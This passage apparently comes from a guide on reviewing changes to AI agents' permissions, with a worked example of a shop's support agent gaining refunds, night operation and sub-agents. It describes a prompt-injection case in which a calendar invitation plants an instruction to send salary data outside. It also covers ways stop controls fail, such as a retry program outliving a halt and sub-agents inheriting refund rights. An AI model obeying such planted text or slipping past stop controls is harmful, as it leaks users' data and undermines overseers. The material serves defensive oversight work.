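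Many organisations may first have to work out who is accountable for each agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

A business with two employees can't fully separate these roles. Its owner could wait a day before approving her own request, write down her reasons, and rely more on limits that her bank enforces. If an agent suggested the change, the person who submits it is the requester and has to understand it well enough to answer the questions.

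### Temporary, emergency and supplier changes

An agent can do as much damage in an hour with a temporary right as with a permanent one, so temporary rights need the same screening. They are easier to approve because they expire automatically. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation for each monthly run. According to IMDA, the authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may access and the maximum total it may transfer, and a secure system outside the agent blocks anything else. When a temporary right ends, someone should check that the agent did not use it to create anything that outlasts it, such as a key or a scheduled job.

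In an emergency, there may be no time for a full review. Suppose a warehouse floods at night and the agent needs to cancel 300 deliveries but doesn't have permission. Two on-call employees could together grant it permission for two hours, limited to those 300 deliveries, while one of them watches. They should not grant any permission that reaches the stop control, and a full review should follow on the next working day. If nobody with authority is available, the software should refuse, the default IMDA recommends when supervisors are unreachable. If the agent needs the same emergency permission a second time, the organisation should consider whether the need is permanent.

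Anyone on call should be free to remove a right in an emergency. Someone still has to screen the removal afterwards.

No one inside the organisation requests a supplier's changes, so the organisation should appoint someone to submit announced changes for screening and look for unannounced ones. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version and a fingerprint of its description, then rechecking the agent's rules when either changes. This would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its version and description stay the same. A supplier can also replace a model without changing its name. Zhao and colleagues point out that logs from the old model then no longer represent the agent. Running the same few test requests every morning could reveal some of these changes.

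MSD limits in advance what a supplier's changes can affect. By default, it lets agents built into a supplier's software act only within that supplier's products, so a new feature cannot reach MSD's other systems unless MSD allows it.

### Approval, expiry and confirmation

After the tests, the approver can approve the change, refuse it, or ask for specific missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues' method also allows the third option. Without it, the approver could easily approve a change after an inconclusive test because the team has already built the feature.

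Approvals should expire because some changes will go unnoticed. Six months seems reasonable for an agent that can move money, and a year for one that only reads, although no evidence supports a particular period. When an approval expires, the agent should lose the right it granted but keep running, since a sudden halt could harm other systems. The reviewer has to check in advance that the agent works safely without that right, and the software should warn the owner several weeks beforehand.

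Once the change is live, someone should check that the running agent matches the approved configuration on every server, as Knight Capital failed to do. They should then try a forbidden action from the agent's account, which IMDA recommends doing before deploying OpenClaw. After two weeks, they should compare the actual volumes and response times with those the reviewer assumed.

### A support agent gains refunds, night work and a sub-agent

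Suppose an online shop sells kitchen appliances. Its support agent reads customers' tickets and drafts replies, which employees check and send. The record lists one credential, operating hours from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and a stop time of 12 minutes. The shop accepts a loss of at most $5,000 from one malfunction. Over the next year, employees request three changes:

| | Refunds up to $200 without approval | Night operation | Sub-agents for supplier claims |
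|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes: $24,000 could go out before a halt | No: the limits stay the same | Yes: the agent would make claims on outside companies |
| Notice | Yes: nobody sees a refund before it goes out | Yes: the supervisor on call is asleep | Yes: no alert covers claims |
| Reach | Yes: refunds use a separate payment key | No: the credentials stay the same | Yes: a claim could continue after the support agent halts |
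| Independence | Yes: the payment account can edit its own limits | No: the permissions stay the same | Yes: sub-agents could get around the refund cap |
| Safety | Yes: an employee could repeat an unrecorded refund | No: customers can wait until morning | Yes: unanswered claims lapse after five days |
| Level | Full review | Limited check | Full review |
| Decision | Approved for six months, with conditions | Refused | Approved for three months, with conditions |

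The payment service would allow ten refunds a minute, which puts $24,000 at risk in 12 minutes. The reviewer has the shop set limits of one refund a minute and 20 a day in the payment service, which reduces that amount to $2,400. An administrator removes the payment account's right to edit its own limits. The developers also make the agent mark a ticket before it pays, so an employee who takes over can see which refunds to check.

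The reviewer decides that a drill passes if it stops the agent within 15 minutes and no refunds follow. The first drill, run on a copy of the shop's systems, fails. The administrator ends the agent's process and revokes its usual credential, but a program that retries failed refunds still has the payment key and sends the last refund 26 minutes after the first. The administrator adds the key and the retry program to the stop procedure, and the next drill ends all refunds within 14 minutes. At one refund a minute, the loss would be $2,800.

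The approver accepts the change for six months. On the first morning, an employee tries to refund $201 to the shop's own card from the agent's account, and the payment service rejects the refund. The new record includes the agent's right to issue refunds, the limits on that right and the 14-minute stop time.

**Night operation.** The support manager then asks to have the agent work through the night. The rate, the amount and the daily cap would not change, so she answers "no" to the question about time. Because only one answer is "yes", the change gets a limited check, and the reviewer arranges an unannounced drill on the test copy.

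At 11:40 p.m. the test agent starts issuing duplicate refunds. An alert reaches the supervisor's phone at 11:46, but she is asleep. By midnight the agent has issued 20 refunds and reached its daily cap. The cap then resets, and the agent issues 20 more before she halts it at 12:38 a.m. The 40 refunds total $8,000, well above the accepted loss.

The approver refuses the request. The manager's answer about time was wrong, and a review of the paperwork alone might not have revealed the error. A cap that covered any 24-hour period would limit the loss to $4,000 even if nobody woke up, so the manager can apply again if the payment service offers such a cap. Meanwhile, the agent drafts refunds at night, the payment service blocks it from issuing them, and an employee approves them in the morning. That smaller change gets its own screening, which includes checking whether the employee has time to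 read the drafts.

**Supplier claims.** When an appliance is faulty, the shop can often recover its cost from the manufacturer. The purchasing team wants the support agent to start sub-agents that collect evidence and submit these claims. The agent would be acting on outside companies and starting other agents, both for the first time. Either change needs a full review, even though the team expects a quick approval because claims bring money in.

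The comparison with the record reveals a problem with refunds, which nobody has asked to change. On the shop's platform, sub-agents would inherit the support agent's rights, including the right to issue refunds. This could happen on real platforms too, since Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock Agents does not automatically narrow authority when one agent calls another. The payment service applies its limits to each account separately, so if the support agent and five sub-agents each had an account, together they could issue $16,800 in refunds during a 14-minute stop. A comparison with last week's settings might have shown only a new claims tool.

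The reviewer has the shop give the sub-agents separate accounts that cannot issue refunds. The shop also runs no more than five sub-agents at a time, limits them to one manufacturer, has an employee approve each claim, and adds an alert for unusual claims. A purchasing clerk will take over open claims if someone halts the agents.

In the drill, the leader orders a stop while a sub-agent is submitting a claim to the manufacturer's test account. All the agents halt within 14 minutes, but the claim stays open, and the manufacturer withdraws claims only by phone during office hours. The approver accepts this because an employee has already checked each claim and the clerk can withdraw a wrong one the next working day. She limits her approval to three months because the shop has little experience of how the manufacturer handles disputed claims. After two weeks, an employee checks that the number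 of sub-agents has stayed within the cap and that none of their accounts can issue refunds.

### Delay and overload

Waiting for a review costs money and can weaken the stop controls. If a sensible request takes weeks to approve, employees may lend the agent their own passwords, which the stop procedure may not cover. People are also less likely to use official controls that are inconvenient. According to IMDA, GovTech dropped the requirement for a complex local set-up from its rules for tool connections so that the rules would be easier to adopt.

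The organisation can reduce delays by screening each request within one working day and approving common changes in advance. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because requests would then be approved unread when reviewers were overloaded.

Consequential changes are usually worth delaying for review. If the refund right saves the appliance shop $100 of staff time per working day, a two-week review costs $1,000 in lost savings. The review reduced the amount at risk in one malfunction from $24,000 to $2,800. Ignoring the reviewers' time, the delay was worthwhile if the chance of such a malfunction during the six-month approval was more than about 5%.

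Overload is harder to solve because the people who understand the stop control often also handle incidents and daily supervision. Stability Solutions, a technology company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents around the clock. If each agent changed once a week and one change in ten needed a full two-day review, those reviews alone would take more than five working days a week.

Software can do the comparison with the record, and when several agents share a tool, one review can cover what the tool does. Each agent still needs its own screening, because a tool may be dangerous only in combination with that agent's other rights. If the review queue keeps growing despite these measures, the organisation has too many powerful agents to supervise. It should leave new rights switched off until reviewers catch up, even if this postpones useful features.

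### Box-ticking and false assurance

People filling in the five-question form can quickly start answering "no" automatically, especially when they want the change. Asking for reasons helps a little, but people can copy those from the last form. Drills are much harder to fake, as the shop's midnight test showed. The organisation can also plant dangerous requests to test its reviewers, as it does with supervisors.

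A supervisor who sees that a change passed a full review may become too confident and watch the agent less closely. The approval should therefore state what the tests found, such as "stopped within 14 minutes in one drill", instead of calling the agent safe.

It is also unclear how much change review reduces incidents, even for ordinary software. *Change management* (2016) reports that after an IT department introduced a formal process for changes, only 17 changes failed and systems were available more of the time. But 17 failures could be few or many, depending on the number of changes, and availability can improve for other reasons, such as new equipment.

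*Learning from Change* (2026) describes how engineers assess and approve IT changes in a regulated environment, and adds scores that predict which changes will cause incidents. Accurate scores could help reviewers focus on the riskiest changes, but they would not be evidence that review prevents incidents.

The evidence for agents is weaker still. None of the agent studies described earlier, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, measured whether reviewing changes reduces incidents. The case for this procedure is therefore based on how stops fail.

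An organisation can collect some evidence by counting how often reviews find a stop control that no longer works. It should also test the stop controls after a random sample of changes made without review.

### Whether live checks make review unnecessary

Surapani and colleagues argue that software should authorise each action when an agent attempts it, taking into account who requested the task and what information led to the action. Someone could extend this argument to say that reviewing permissions is unnecessary, because a new permission does nothing until the agent uses it. Software can check the actual use as it happens, whereas a reviewer has to imagine it months in advance.

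One of their examples shows how well this could work. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The live check blocks the assistant from reading the salary data or sending the email because the user asked only for a summary of meetings. It doesn't have to detect that the instruction is an attack. A review of the assistant's general permissions might have allowed both actions, since an office assistant could reasonably need them for other tasks.

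Live checks are often better than reviews at catching individual bad actions. They are slower than simple permission checks, but the delay matters little for most office work. Even if each check took a tenth of a second, a task with 200 tool calls would take only 20 seconds longer.

Live checks do less to protect the ability to stop an agent. A live check decides whether an action may start, but it doesn't wake a supervisor, recall an order that a supplier has accepted, or train employees to take over. It also depends on written rules, and changing those rules can weaken the ability to stop the agent as much as granting a new permission can. Nor do live checks solve the problem of harm that builds up from actions that are each acceptable.

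Surapani and colleagues also suggest requiring new authorisation when an agent's capabilities change significantly, so they do not treat live checks as a complete replacement for review. Good live checks can reduce the amount of review needed. If the appliance shop's payment service capped the combined refunds from all the shop's agents over any 24-hour period, adding sub-agents would not raise the maximum refund loss. The reviewer could then spend more time on the supplier claims.
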